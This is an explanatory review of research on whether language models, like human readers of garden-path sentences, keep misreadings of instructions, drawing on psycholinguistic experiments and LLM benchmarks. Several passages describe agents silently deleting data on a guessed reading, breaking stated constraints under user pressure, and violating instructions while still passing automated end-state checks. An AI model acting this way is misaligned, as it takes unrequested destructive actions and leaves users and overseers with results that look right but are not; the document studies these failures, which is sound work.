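# Do language models keep misreadings of the instructions they appear to follow?

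## What it means to follow an instruction on a wrong reading

Companies train language models, which are programs that predict text one piece at a time, to carry out written instructions such as summarising letters, writing code and tidying files. People often judge the work by a quick look at the result, so they may not notice when a model produces something that seems to fit the request but is based on a wrong reading of it, or on one the model only partly corrected. Psychologists have found that people who misread a sentence and then correct themselves often keep part of the first reading, and are confident in it. It is harder to test whether language models do the same with instructions, because a model can fail an instruction for reasons unrelated to how it read the words.

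### Four causes of failure

Suppose a table lists 500 customers, 60 of whom have no phone number, and a user tells a model, "Clean up the missing entries." One user might want the model to find the 60 numbers and fill them in, while another might want the 60 rows deleted. Either way, the model returns a table with no blank cells, so both users would be satisfied if they only checked for blanks. They would have to count the rows to tell whether the model filled in the numbers (500 rows) or deleted the customers (440 rows).

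Automatic checks can have the same weakness. *MultiVerse* (2026) is a benchmark that tests tool-using agents, including some that run on GPT-6 Astra. Some of its tasks add rules about how to do a job that a reference model could do without them. In 30.6% of the failed attempts on these tasks, the agent broke an instruction but still passed every check on the end state and the final reply.

If the model deletes the 60 rows without mentioning it, the cause is gap-filling. The instruction left open a choice that mattered, and the model guessed. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes nearly the same case, in which an agent assumes that "clean up" means dropping missing values and writes the code without asking. *ClarEval* calls this "silent failure", and it was the most common error when the agent had only one turn. A guess can also turn out well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) calls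 it "safety-by-luck" when an agent misses an ambiguity and happens to pick the less risky reading.

The other causes become visible only when the instruction is unambiguous. Suppose the user writes, "Fill in the missing phone numbers from last year's list, leave the cell blank if there is none, and delete no rows." A model that deletes rows is now plainly wrong, but it could have made this mistake in three ways.

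A model told to "delete no rows" may return a May table with rows missing for any of three reasons, and the table looks the same in each case. The model may have misread the instruction, acting on a meaning that the words do not have, for instance by taking it to cover only the customers on last year's list. It may have overridden the instruction, which means it represented the instruction correctly but did something more habitual or convenient instead, such as running the usual command for discarding incomplete rows. Or it may have lost track of the instruction, which means it had the instruction right at the start but failed to apply it later. For example, it may have had twelve monthly tables to do, kept every row from January to April, and begun dropping rows in May.

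### Telling the causes apart

The remedy depends on the cause. Plainer wording may cure a misreading and a question to the user may close a gap, but neither does much about a habit. Four simple tests should give different results:

| Test | Misreading | Gap-filling | Overriding | Losing track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to explain the instruction in its own words | Wrong account | Account contains a choice the user never made | Right account | Right account |
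| Reword the instruction more plainly and settle every open choice | Failure mostly goes | Failure mostly goes | Failure mostly stays | Failure mostly stays |
| Ask for the habitual thing instead | Depends on the wording | Depends on the guess | Failure goes | Little change |
| Compare early and late parts of the output | Wrong from the start | One guess from the start | Usually wrong from the start | Right, then wrong |

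Real failures will be messier than this, and each test has a weak spot.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) used a restatement test on seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model drafted a research proposal from a brief with hard constraints while a scripted user kept pressing it with requests such as "Make it more novel". When asked in a side conversation to repeat the constraints, the models did so almost perfectly, but many of their proposals stretched or broke them. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, found this in 7.9% of the pressured runs for GPT-5.4 and in 93.4% for the older open model Llama-3.3-70B; every model's rate was higher with GPT-5.4 as judge. Forgetting cannot explain this, but misreading might partly, because the test asked for the constraints word for word with the brief still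 in view, and a model can copy a sentence that it reads wrongly. A paraphrase, or an answer to a question about a case the constraint forbids, would be better evidence of how the model reads it.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. A second model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs showed an understanding of the problem's conditions, and the researchers scored accuracy only on the runs that passed. One puzzle starts with a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, so the population never grows. A reasoning model took them to be "temporarily infertile" and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version of the puzzle. Jang and colleagues call this overriding, but overriding is not always clearly distinct from misreading. This case could equally be called a misreading caused by habit, since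 the model changed the puzzle's condition in its reasoning.

To measure directly how much habit affects a model's answers, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models the same questions under two instructions, such as "pick the correct option" and "pick an incorrect one". Among the questions a model got right under the normal instruction, they measured how often it gave the same right answer when told not to. On one set of school reading tests, the rate was 95.7% for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) and 4.2% for the largest (27 billion). The smallest model could therefore do the task but usually didn't follow the changed instruction. To find out whether it had registered the word "incorrect", one would also have to ask it to restate the instruction.

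A model's losing track of an instruction is easiest to see when the rule is too simple to misread. In McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), coding agents, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to begin every function they wrote with the same short comment. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session, though not steadily, and the first omission typically came at the fourth function. McMillan noticed this trend during the analysis and had not set out to test it. Xiang's *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. Xiang fed small open models pairs of different prompts followed by identical text. The difference between the models' internal states under the two prompts shrank as the text grew longer, even though the prompts stayed in the context.

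Gap-filling can show up as variation between runs, because an instruction that leaves room lets an agent take different reasonable routes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes this pattern and compares agents' success before and after a rewrite that makes the goal explicit. But an agent can also fill a gap the same way every time, for example if it always takes "clean up" to mean deletion.

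*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left everything else unchanged, to see whether agents would keep acting. If they do, sensible-looking actions are weak evidence that an agent used its instruction at all. Evidence from inside the model also has limits. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal states, may find the correct instruction there, but that alone does not identify how the model gets from information to action (*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, 2026).

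### Garden paths and good-enough reading

Misreading is the cause that psycholinguists, who study how people process language, know best. Their standard tool is the garden-path sentence, whose beginning invites a reading that a later word rules out. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, used this one:

*While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods.*

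Most people stumble at "ran". Until then, "the deer" looks like what the man hunted, since people usually hunt something and no comma separates the two. But "ran" needs a subject, and the only candidate is "the deer". The reader has to go back and find a reading that fits all the words, which is called reanalysis.

Full reanalysis takes two steps. The reader must make "the deer" the subject of "ran" and stop reading it as the object of "hunted", so that the man is hunting something the sentence does not name. A reader who takes only the first step still thinks the man was hunting the deer that ran into the woods. The sentence now feels complete, so nothing prompts further repair, and the belief that the man hunted the deer remains as a lingering misinterpretation.

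Readers might answer "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" without misreading the sentence, because if a man is hunting and a deer runs off, it is reasonable to guess that he was after the deer. Christianson and colleagues therefore compared the sentence with versions that mention the same events but do not mislead, such as "While the man hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods". Only the extra "yes" answers for the misleading sentence count as traces of the misreading. Tests on language models need the same kind of control.

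Why would anyone stop halfway? Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues gave an answer in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, a paper of 2002. Older theories held that people work out a complete and accurate structure for each sentence. On the good-enough view, as Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension*, later put it, people build only what the task in front of them needs. The theory comes down to three claims:

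- Ambiguities stay unresolved. After "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated", a reader may never decide who did the scratching.
- Heuristics replace full analysis. One rule of thumb takes the first noun as the doer, so some people come away from "The dog was bitten by the man" with a dog that bites.
- Depth depends on the task. Someone who expects a question about who scratched whom will analyse the sentence more closely than someone who expects an easy one.

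Direct tests have given these claims uneven support, and it is least clear which heuristics people use.

Instructions can cause the same kind of misreading. "Before you save the old version has to go" at first seems to be about saving the old version, but the full sentence means that the old version must be deleted before saving. An assistant that partly keeps the first reading might back up the old version elsewhere and then delete the original. The folder would look right, but the assistant would have failed if the user wanted every copy gone, for example because the file held private data.

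### What a language model does with earlier words

Most current language models are causal, meaning that they process text from left to right and never use a later word to process an earlier one. (They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "word" will do here.) For each word the model computes internal states, lists of numbers that represent the word in its context, through a stack of layers. Within a layer, words exchange information through attention. From the state of each word $s$ the model derives a key $k_s$, which other words can match against, and a value $v_s$, the content they receive. The word $t$ that the model is now processing has a query $q_t$, and it collects a weighted average of the values so far:

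$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{s\le t} w_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad w_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key and query vectors. A close match between query and key gives a large weight. The sums stop at $t$, so later words don't affect earlier ones. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the keys and values of past words never change, so a model can store and reuse them for every new word.

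By the time the model reads "ran", it has already computed its states for "the deer" from those words and "While the man hunted" alone. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, compares this sentence with "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the man does hunt the deer. The two sentences are identical up to "deer", so the states for "the deer" are identical too. Any later computation that uses those states gets the same information from them in both cases. The model can only look back at these stored states, whereas a human reader can reread the words.

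This makes a kept misreading possible but not certain. The model computes the states of "ran into the woods" after the correction, so they can carry the right analysis. If later words attend mostly to those states, the old reading may have no effect. As Ding notes, the architecture alone does not determine which states later text will use. That has to be measured, and Ding did find traces of the rejected reading in open models.

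Frozen states aren't necessary either. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, built a variant that keeps updating the keys of earlier words as the text goes on, and they give garden-path sentences as one reason for it. Another reason, which bears on the good-enough claim about tasks, is that when a question follows a passage, an ordinary causal model computes the states of the passage before it processes the question. A person told in advance what to look for can read more closely. A model gets that benefit only if the request comes first, or if it goes over the material again in new text.

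### Three questions in one

The question "Does the model keep the wrong reading?" is too broad for the evidence and needs to be split into three. The instruction about the old version illustrates the split.

A tester asks the model whether the user wants to keep the old version. If the model answers yes, it has given a wrong answer about the text.

Even if the model answers correctly, the rejected reading might make it more likely, some sentences later, to write as if saving the old version were part of the plan. This measurable effect is the residue, and researchers usually look for it in the probabilities a model gives to possible next words.

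Does the model act on it? To find out, someone has to look for the backup.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. In Ding's experiments, sentences that drew more wrong answers did not consistently leave more residue; the correlation across items ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, depending on the model. A model can also answer correctly about its instructions and still not follow them. *StateWise* (2026) reports on training that taught two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to track almost perfectly which of a user's constraints were in force, but did not teach them to obey those constraints. After the training, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, went back to following constraints the user had withdrawn roughly twice as often as before.

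## What human readers keep after correcting a misreading

Much of what psychologists know about lingering misreadings starts from five experiments that Christianson and colleagues ran on students at Michigan State University. In two of them, students read sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", answered the question "Did Bill hunt the deer?" and rated their confidence in the answer from 1 to 4. The right answer is no, because the sentence doesn't say what Bill was hunting. Each student saw only one version of each of the 42 such sentences. The researchers mixed in 92 ordinary sentences, 42 of which had the same clause order but "yes" as the right answer, so students couldn't do well by answering no whenever they saw that order.

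### Wrong answers, confidently given

In some versions the deer ran into the woods, and in others it "paced in the zoo", where Bill is unlikely to be hunting it. The sentence called the animal either "the deer" or "the deer that was brown and graceful", and the longer phrase keeps the reader misreading the sentence for longer. In the control sentence, Bill hunted something else ("While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods"). One group of 36 students saw the words flash up one at a time. Another 36 saw the whole sentence and pressed a button when they had read it.

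| Share of wrong "yes" answers | One word at a time | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Woods, short description | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| Woods, long description | 51.2% | 43.7% |
| Zoo, short description | 20.2% | 11.1% |
| Zoo, long description | 43.7% | 31.4% |
| Pheasant control, short description | 21.4% | 10.7% |
| Pheasant control, long description | 31.0% | 16.3% |

When the misreading was plausible, students in the word-by-word group wrongly said yes 47.6% of the time, against 26.2% for control sentences. In the whole-sentence group, where students could read at their own pace, the rates were lower, at 36.1% and 13.5%. The gap between misleading and control sentences was about the same in both groups (21 and 23 percentage points), so flashing the words too quickly can't have caused it.

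Plausibility mattered a good deal. Students did about as well with the short zoo sentences as with the controls, so people seem able to drop a wrong reading that makes no sense if they haven't held it for long. The effect of length is harder to interpret, because students also made more errors on the longer controls. In the whole-sentence group, the long description added 15 points to the errors on the plausible misleading sentences and about 6 to those on the controls, as one would expect if a misreading is harder to give up the longer it is held. In the word-by-word group, the long description didn't add more errors to the plausible sentences than to the controls.

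The students who answered incorrectly did not seem to be guessing. For the plausible short sentences in the word-by-word group, confidence averaged 3.23 for wrong answers and 3.30 for right ones. For the long ones, it was slightly higher for wrong answers (3.25 against 3.12). The gap was larger for the short control sentences, where confidence averaged 2.81 for wrong answers and 3.57 for right ones. A reader's confidence is therefore little help in telling whether a misreading has survived.

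### Misreading or inference?

The pheasant control tells the reader what Bill was hunting, which gives them a reason to say no that the misleading sentence doesn't. Christianson and colleagues therefore also tested a version with the clauses reversed. "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" contains the same information as the misleading sentence, but the reader can't take the deer for the object of "hunted". If people say yes only because a hunter and a deer appear in the same scene, they should say yes just as often here, or perhaps more often, since the deer now comes before the hunting.

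In an experiment with 24 students, 62.1% of answers to questions like "Did Harry chew the steak?" were wrong after garden-path sentences such as "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor." Reversing the clauses removes the garden path, but 49.2% of answers were still wrong, so the garden path added only 13 points. Nearly all of that increase came from sentences in which the noun came early, as in "the steak that was brown and juicy" (73.3% wrong with the garden path, 50.8% without). When the noun came late, as in "the brown and juicy steak", the garden path made little difference (50.8% against 47.5%). The researchers' explanation is that readers give the steak its role when they reach the noun, so they believe the misreading for longer when the noun comes early.

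Verbs such as "dress" and "bathe" give a cleaner test. "While the man hunted" leaves open what he hunted, but "While Anna dressed" means that Anna dressed herself. A reader who has fully corrected a misreading of "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" has no reason to think that she dressed the baby. Yet readers answered that she did 65.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the clauses were reversed. In another group, adding a comma after "dressed" cut the errors from 57.3% to 11.5%. Each group had only 16 students, but the differences are very large, and they are the best evidence that readers keep the misreading itself.

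When Christianson and colleagues asked "Did the steak fall to the floor?", only 11.7% of the answers after misleading sentences were wrong. Most readers had therefore noticed the problem and found the right subject for "fell". Many of them must also have believed that Harry chewed the steak, since the rates of these two answers add up to far more than 100%. The researchers concluded that a comprehension test finds a lingering misreading only if its questions cover the exact point on which the readings differ. An experimenter who had asked only whether the steak was juicy, or whether it fell, would have thought that people understood the sentence.

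### Tests that don't suggest the wrong answer

Asking "Did the man hunt the deer?" creates another problem, because it reminds readers of the rejected reading. Perhaps they had dropped the idea, or had not yet settled on a final reading, and accepted it only because of the question.

To avoid this, *Lingering Misinterpretations in Garden-Path Sentences* (Patson, Darowski and colleagues, 2009) used paraphrases instead of questions. Fifty students read 24 of the original sentences, half of them with a comma that prevents the misreading, and typed what each one meant in their own words. For "While Anna bathed the baby spit up on the bed", the paraphrase "The baby spit up on the bed while Anna took a bath" counted as a full correction, and "Anna bathed the baby and it spit up on the bed" counted as a partial one. Two assistants sorted the paraphrases without knowing which version the student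 had read.

Of the paraphrases of misleading sentences, 72% were partial corrections and 21% were full ones. When the sentences had a comma, 29% were partial and 62% were full. Only a few students ignored the second clause. So people produce the blended reading without prompting, and more often than one might expect from the yes/no experiments. But a paraphrase typed after the sentence has disappeared also depends on memory, and some students may have pieced together a plausible story from the words they recalled. That would help explain the 29%, but not why removing the comma more than doubled the figure.

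Patson and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Van Gompel and colleagues (2006) gave people sentences such as "While the man was visiting the children … played outside", with or without a comma after "visiting", and then had them write a new sentence. After the version without the comma, people were more likely to give their own verb an object, as in "When the doctor was visiting the patient". People tend to reuse structures they have just processed, so the rejected structure must still have been available. Of all the human experiments, this comes closest to a test for residue, but it does not show what people believed about the man and the children.

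Eye tracking can pick up such after-effects while people are still reading. *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) first tested whether readers ever build the correct structure. The 24 participants read sentences that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried and gave himself" and went on to say that he gave himself about five days to reply. Another version replaced "father" with "mother", which clashes with "himself". Readers can notice the clash only after working out that the parent is the subject of "gave", not just the person the bank manager telephoned.

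Readers did notice the clash. The researchers measured the time from first looking at "himself" to moving past it, including any looks back. The clash raised this time from 314 to 434 milliseconds in the misleading sentences and from 282 to 400 in versions with a comma. The increase was about 120 milliseconds in both, so within a few words of the correction, readers had a structure good enough to attach "himself" to the right person.

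In a second experiment, 28 people read a misleading sentence followed by one that made sense only on the correct reading of the first. The first began "While Frank dried off the truck that was dark green was peed on", and the second began "Frank quickly finished drying himself off". Readers' first pass over "himself off" took 341 milliseconds, compared with 301 when a comma had kept them from thinking that Frank dried the truck. When "grass" replaced "truck", the difference disappeared (310 milliseconds without the comma and 316 with it), presumably because people don't normally dry off grass.

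The follow-up sentence doesn't mention drying a truck, so the text itself did not revive the misreading. The effect is small, however, and appeared in only one of the three reading measures. Slattery and colleagues take this pattern to suggest that readers had the right structure but were briefly slowed by what remained of the old one. If readers had failed to correct the first sentence, they should have gone back to it when the second contradicted their reading, but the measure that includes looking back showed no reliable difference.

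### Misreadings that show in an action

*The Kindergarten-Path Effect*, published by Trueswell, Sekerina and colleagues in 1999, is the best-known study that asked people to do what a sentence said, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers gave five-year-olds toys and instructions such as "Put the frog on the napkin in the box". The toys included a frog on a napkin, an empty napkin and a box. At first, "on the napkin" sounds like where the frog should go, but "in the box" shows that the phrase only describes which frog to move.

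Many of the children put the frog on the empty napkin. Some then moved it to the box, in effect combining the two readings. Anyone who looked only at where the frog ended up would think these children had followed the instruction. The children made few such mistakes with "Put the frog that's on the napkin in the box", so the task was not too hard for them.

Adults almost always moved the frog straight to the box, though they often looked at the empty napkin on the way. They had evidently considered the wrong reading but didn't act on it. This is consistent with the experiments with written sentences, because someone looking at a frog and two napkins can check a reading against the scene, while someone answering a question about Anna and the baby has only a memory of the words. Still, the evidence for lingering misreadings in adults comes mostly from what they report and how they read, much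 less from what they do.

People can also misread an instruction that contains no garden path. Christianson and colleagues mention experiments from the 1970s in which Fillenbaum gave people odd sentences such as "Don't print that or I won't sue you". People paraphrased it as a normal threat, roughly "If you print that I'll sue you", replacing the literal meaning with something a person would be likely to say. Christianson and colleagues also cite research on longer texts, in which readers often go on being influenced by a statement that the text has since corrected.

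### Reading for the expected question

The good-enough account predicts that people will read differently depending on the questions they expect. Swets, Desmet and colleagues tested this in *Underspecification of Syntactic Ambiguities* (2008). They compared ambiguous sentences, like the one about the maid, the princess and the scratching, with unambiguous ones, such as "The son of the princess who scratched himself in public was terribly humiliated". Some participants expected questions about who had done the scratching, and others expected only superficial questions.

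Participants who expected superficial questions read the ambiguous sentences faster than the clear ones, which suggests they weren't trying to work out who scratched whom. This speed advantage disappeared when participants expected to be asked about that. Tan and Foltz (2020) repeated the experiment with Chinese learners of English and again found that the type of question affected reading times.

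These readers apparently never chose a reading, so they had no rejected one to keep. They resemble an assistant that starts work without settling what an ambiguous request means. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Logačev and Vasishth (2016) fitted computational models to the same data and concluded that readers rarely leave such ambiguities open, if they do so at all.

By November 2022, 531 works had cited the 2002 paper that introduced the good-enough account, but by one count only 21 of them directly tested its claims on healthy adults, with mixed results. The claims about unresolved ambiguity and the influence of the task have the best support. One problem is that the theory doesn't specify in advance how closely a given task requires people to read, so it can explain either superficial or close reading after the fact. Experiments like the one by Swets and colleagues are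 informative because they vary the task while keeping the sentences the same.

### Why the old reading survives

Researchers disagree about why readers keep the misreading. Christianson and colleagues proposed that readers stop repairing the sentence too soon, once they have found a subject for "ran". Christianson's group later found that readers with a smaller working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds, were worse at answering "Did Anna dress herself?" This fits the proposal if finishing the repair takes effort.

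Slattery and colleagues think that readers finish building the new structure but fail to discard the old one, which then fades over time. Their evidence is less decisive than it may look, because the word "himself" tests whether readers have repaired the second clause, which Christianson and colleagues already believed they usually do. It does not test whether readers have stopped giving "telephoned" an object, the step they supposedly skip.

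The old reading may also survive as a trace in memory. Patson and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaschak and Glenberg (2004), who taught people a construction from some regional dialects, "This meal needs cooked given that dinner is in an hour". People new to the construction tend to expect a noun after "cooked". After training, people were faster to read "This meal needs cooked vegetables", which does have a noun there, apparently because they remembered the analysis they had to abandon during training. But learning an unfamiliar construction may bring out strategies that people don't use in ordinary reading.

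Wrong answers may also come from faulty memory. Bader and Meng (2018) tested German speakers on passives and object-first sentences, which are not garden paths but which people often seem to misunderstand. Participants could judge whether such a sentence was plausible, which requires knowing who did what, but made mistakes when asked to name the doer. They may have understood the sentence but forgotten the details by the time they were asked. This objection applies to any experiment that relies on questions or paraphrases, but much less to those that measure reading times.

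In *Why Do Readers Answer Questions Incorrectly After Reading Garden-path Sentences?*, Qian and Garnsey (2015) found no evidence that people give wrong answers because they stop repairing a misreading early. If they did, they should spend less time on the words that reveal the mistake, in this case "ran into", before a wrong answer. The 32 readers spent an average of 455 milliseconds per word there before a right answer and 445 before a wrong one, a difference well within chance. In a second experiment, with 48 people, Qian and Garnsey recorded the P600, a brain response that tends to be larger when people have to revise a sentence. It was no larger before right answers than before wrong ones.

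The plausibility of the event in the question did predict the answers. Qian and Garnsey conclude that a "yes" may mainly reflect what the reader finds likely, not whether the reader fully corrected the sentence. This is a fair warning about questions on hunters and deer. But plausibility cannot be the whole explanation, because their participants made more errors without the comma than with it (67% versus 51% in one experiment, 57% versus 46% in the other), and the comma doesn't change how likely a man is to hunt a deer. The result also doesn't count against Slattery and colleagues, who would expect readers to revise the sentence fully and still keep the old reading.

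Chromý raised a more serious challenge in *The type of garden-path matters*, a manuscript published in 2022 as *When readers fail to form a coherent representation of garden-path sentences*. Chromý pointed out that nearly all earlier studies had asked only about the initial misreading. If people also make more mistakes on other questions, the sentences may just be confusing.

Czech allows a garden path that is hard to reproduce in English. Word for word, one of the sentences runs "boys chased dog and cat in attic worried grey rodents". At first it seems that the boys chased both animals. The case endings then show that the cat belongs to a second clause, in which grey rodents worried the cat. In the control sentence, the ending of "cat" marks it as the start of a new clause at once, and it is the cat that worries the rodents. Chromý asked 76 students one of four questions about each sentence:

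| Question | Errors after garden path | Errors after control |
|---|---|---|
| Did the boys chase the cat? (the misreading) | 53.1% | 13.2% |
| Did the rodents worry the cat? | 42.1% | 7.9% |
| Did the boys chase the dog? | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| Did the rodents worry the dog? | 26.8% | 7.9% |

Nothing in the sentence suggests, at any stage of reading, that the rodents worried the dog. Yet readers said they did in a quarter of their answers, which a lingering misreading can't explain. Chromý infers that some readers ended up with no coherent picture of the sentence. Still, the garden path added 40 points to errors on the question about the misreading and only 19 to errors on the question about the rodents and the dog. General confusion therefore probably accounts for part of the effect, but researchers can't estimate how much without a question like the one about the rodents and the dog.

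The English sentences seem to cause less confusion of this sort. In the experiment with Harry and the steak, errors about what fell to the floor rose only from 7.1% to 11.7%, a much smaller increase than for errors about what Harry chewed. Some garden paths leave no detectable misreading. Chromý cites a study of sentences such as "The publisher called up the editor and the author refused", in which readers without a misleading context made between 7% and 11% errors whether or not the sentence had a garden path. Chromý thinks the outcome depends on how hard the misreading is to correct. Readers fully correct the easy cases, keep part of the wrong reading in harder ones, and may lose track of the sentence in the hardest.

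The latest experiments make it harder to blame lingering misreadings on haste. Ceháková and Chromý, in *Reading longer does not help*, asked 384 readers about 48 Czech garden-path sentences. Their English illustration is "While the thief hid the jewels sparkled brightly". Readers who took longer did better on most questions, including "Did the thief hide the jewels?", whether or not the sentence was misleading. But on "Did the thief hide himself?", which asks for the correct reading of the misread part, they did better only when the sentence had no garden path. Where in the sentence people spent the time also made no difference, which suggests that slow readers are more careful in general rather than using the extra time to repair a misreading. People who had misread the sentence seemed to hold on to one reading or the other, however long they looked. The researchers did not assign reading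 times, so the results can't establish what would happen if a hasty reader were made to slow down.

*Garden-path sentences processing in Czech* (2026), a doctoral thesis at Charles University in Prague, compared several predictors of when a misreading is likely to survive, using a varied set of sentences. The best predictor of both reading times and wrong answers was how likely people were to choose the wrong reading in the first place, as measured by a task in which they complete unfinished text. It outperformed the plausibility of the event, the frequency of the words in large text collections, and estimates of how surprising each word is. The thesis also used open-ended questions, and the replies ranged from fully coherent readings to fragments that each made sense alone but could not belong to one sentence. Yes/no questions would have hidden much of that variety, but they make it easy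 to compare readers with machines. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) put comprehension questions about garden-path sentences to both people and language models.

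## Comprehension tests of language models

Amouyal and colleagues wanted to know what makes sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" hard, and whether people and models find them hard for the same reasons. They tested three explanations, any or all of which could be true:

- The word order misleads. Readers never fully undo their first reading. Reversing the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted") should then reduce errors, because it removes the garden path.
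- The event is plausible. Readers connect a hunter with a deer wherever the two appear in a sentence. Errors should then fall if the sentence mentions something people don't normally hunt, as in "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods".
- The verb leaves a gap. A man who hunts must be hunting something, so readers pick the nearest candidate. "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" should be easier, because a boy can simply wash himself.

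### The same questions for people and models

The researchers used 45 sets of sentences with verbs like "hunt" and 24 with verbs like "wash", 228 sentences in all. About half the sets came from the experiments of Christianson and colleagues. Each sentence had a simple question ("Did the deer run into the woods?") and a question about the misreading ("Did the man hunt the deer?"). Each participant read one sentence, shown one word every half second, and had five seconds to answer one question. Ten people answered each of the 456 questions.

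They got 95.4% of the simple questions right, so most of them had followed the sentence, but they got only 37.0% of the questions about the misreading right. That average includes the versions with reversed clauses and other sentences that have no garden path. The results supported all three explanations. Plausibility mattered most. For sentences like the one about the deer, the effect of clause order just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065).

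The models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, saw the whole sentence and a few worked examples without garden paths. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, averaging 78% over the same mixture of sentences. Larger models were more like people in which sentences they tended to get wrong. Amouyal and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different results. *Incremental comprehension of garden-path sentences by large language models* (2024), by Li and colleagues, found that four models made parsing errors like those of people. Irwin and colleagues found in 2023 that BERT, a small model from 2018, also misread garden paths, but with a different pattern of errors.

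### "Not necessarily"

Strictly, the answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "not necessarily". Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge this but, like earlier experimenters, count "no" as right. The models were prompted to answer yes or no, so even one that had analysed the sentence perfectly had to give an answer that the sentence doesn't support. Some prompts also began with a statement that the model was the subject of a linguistic experiment, which may have encouraged it to answer as a person would.

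Language models also guess at unstated events when the text contains no garden-path sentence. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT short passages that hinted at an event without stating it. In one, Sharon steps on a piece of glass, and ChatGPT was asked, "Did she cut her foot?" It answered yes 51% of the time when the next sentence fitted the hint (Sharon calls for help) and 26% of the time when the next sentence was about something else (Sharon had been looking for her watch).

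A model that answers "yes" to the question about the man and the deer may therefore have kept the misreading or made a reasonable inference. As in the experiments on human readers, reversing the clauses helps to separate the two, and so does using verbs like "wash", for which "no" is the right answer. An implausible object also removes most of the reason to guess.

### How much the garden path adds

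The table gives the error rates of four OpenAI models, calculated from the published scores.

| Sentence | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hunted", deer, garden path | 91.3% | 82.8% | 94.2% | 32.0% |
| "Hunted", deer, clauses reversed | 84.3% | 87.9% | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| "Hunted", child, garden path | 38.0% | 20.8% | 47.1% | 11.1% |
| "Hunted", child, clauses reversed | 17.3% | 16.7% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
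| "Washed", garden path | 77.7% | 61.6% | 76.9% | 8.3% |
| "Washed", clauses reversed | 17.5% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Most of the errors about the deer have little to do with the garden path. GPT-4's error rate was 91.3% with the garden path and 84.3% without it, so the garden path accounts for about 7 of the 91 points. GPT-4o and o1-preview made more errors when the clauses were reversed, perhaps because a reader who has just read about the deer assumes it was the animal being hunted. Half of o1-preview's errors came on plausible sentences with reversed clauses, where there was no misreading to keep. People showed a similar pattern, answering 86.7% of the questions wrongly after plausible garden-path sentences and 80.9% after the reversed ones, a difference of about 6 points.

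When the clauses were reversed, replacing the deer with a child cut the models' errors by 48 to 71 points. Neither sentence contains a garden path, so this drop is a fair measure of how much the models rely on what is likely.

The results for "washed" were very different, and here the models do seem to have kept the misreading. The garden path raised GPT-4's error rate by 60 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 32, and GPT-4o-mini made errors only when the garden path was present. o1-preview also made nearly all of its errors when the garden path was present, but it made few.

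Even these sentences don't exclude inference completely. The 24 sets include "While the mechanic turned the wheel made weird noises", where readers would more naturally suppose that the mechanic turned the wheel than that he turned round. Reversing the clauses also changes the word order. A comma after "washed" would have kept the order, but Amouyal and colleagues didn't include that version. Wrong answers also don't reliably show what happens inside a model, since Ding found no consistent link between them and the residue.

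### Paraphrases and pictures

Amouyal and colleagues also asked models to split each sentence into two simpler ones, so that the wording of a question would not suggest the misreading. The correct split is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." A program checked that only one of the two sentences contained "hunted" and that this sentence did not contain "deer". The researchers left out models that often got the format wrong.

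Nearly all the remaining models split more than 90% of the reversed sentences correctly, whatever the verb or object. On the yes/no questions, however, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered wrongly for more than 80% of the reversed sentences about plausible events. A model can evidently answer that the man hunted the deer without including this in a paraphrase, which suggests that many of those answers were guesses. Every model wrote more wrong paraphrases for garden-path sentences than for reversed ones, and among the garden-path sentences, it wrote the fewest for the implausible ones.

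The comparison favours the reversed sentences, though. A model can split "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" at "while" without understanding it, whereas nothing in the garden-path version marks where to split. The paraphrases also agreed only moderately with the answers to the questions. When a model paraphrased one sentence correctly and another incorrectly, it did better on the question about the first in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

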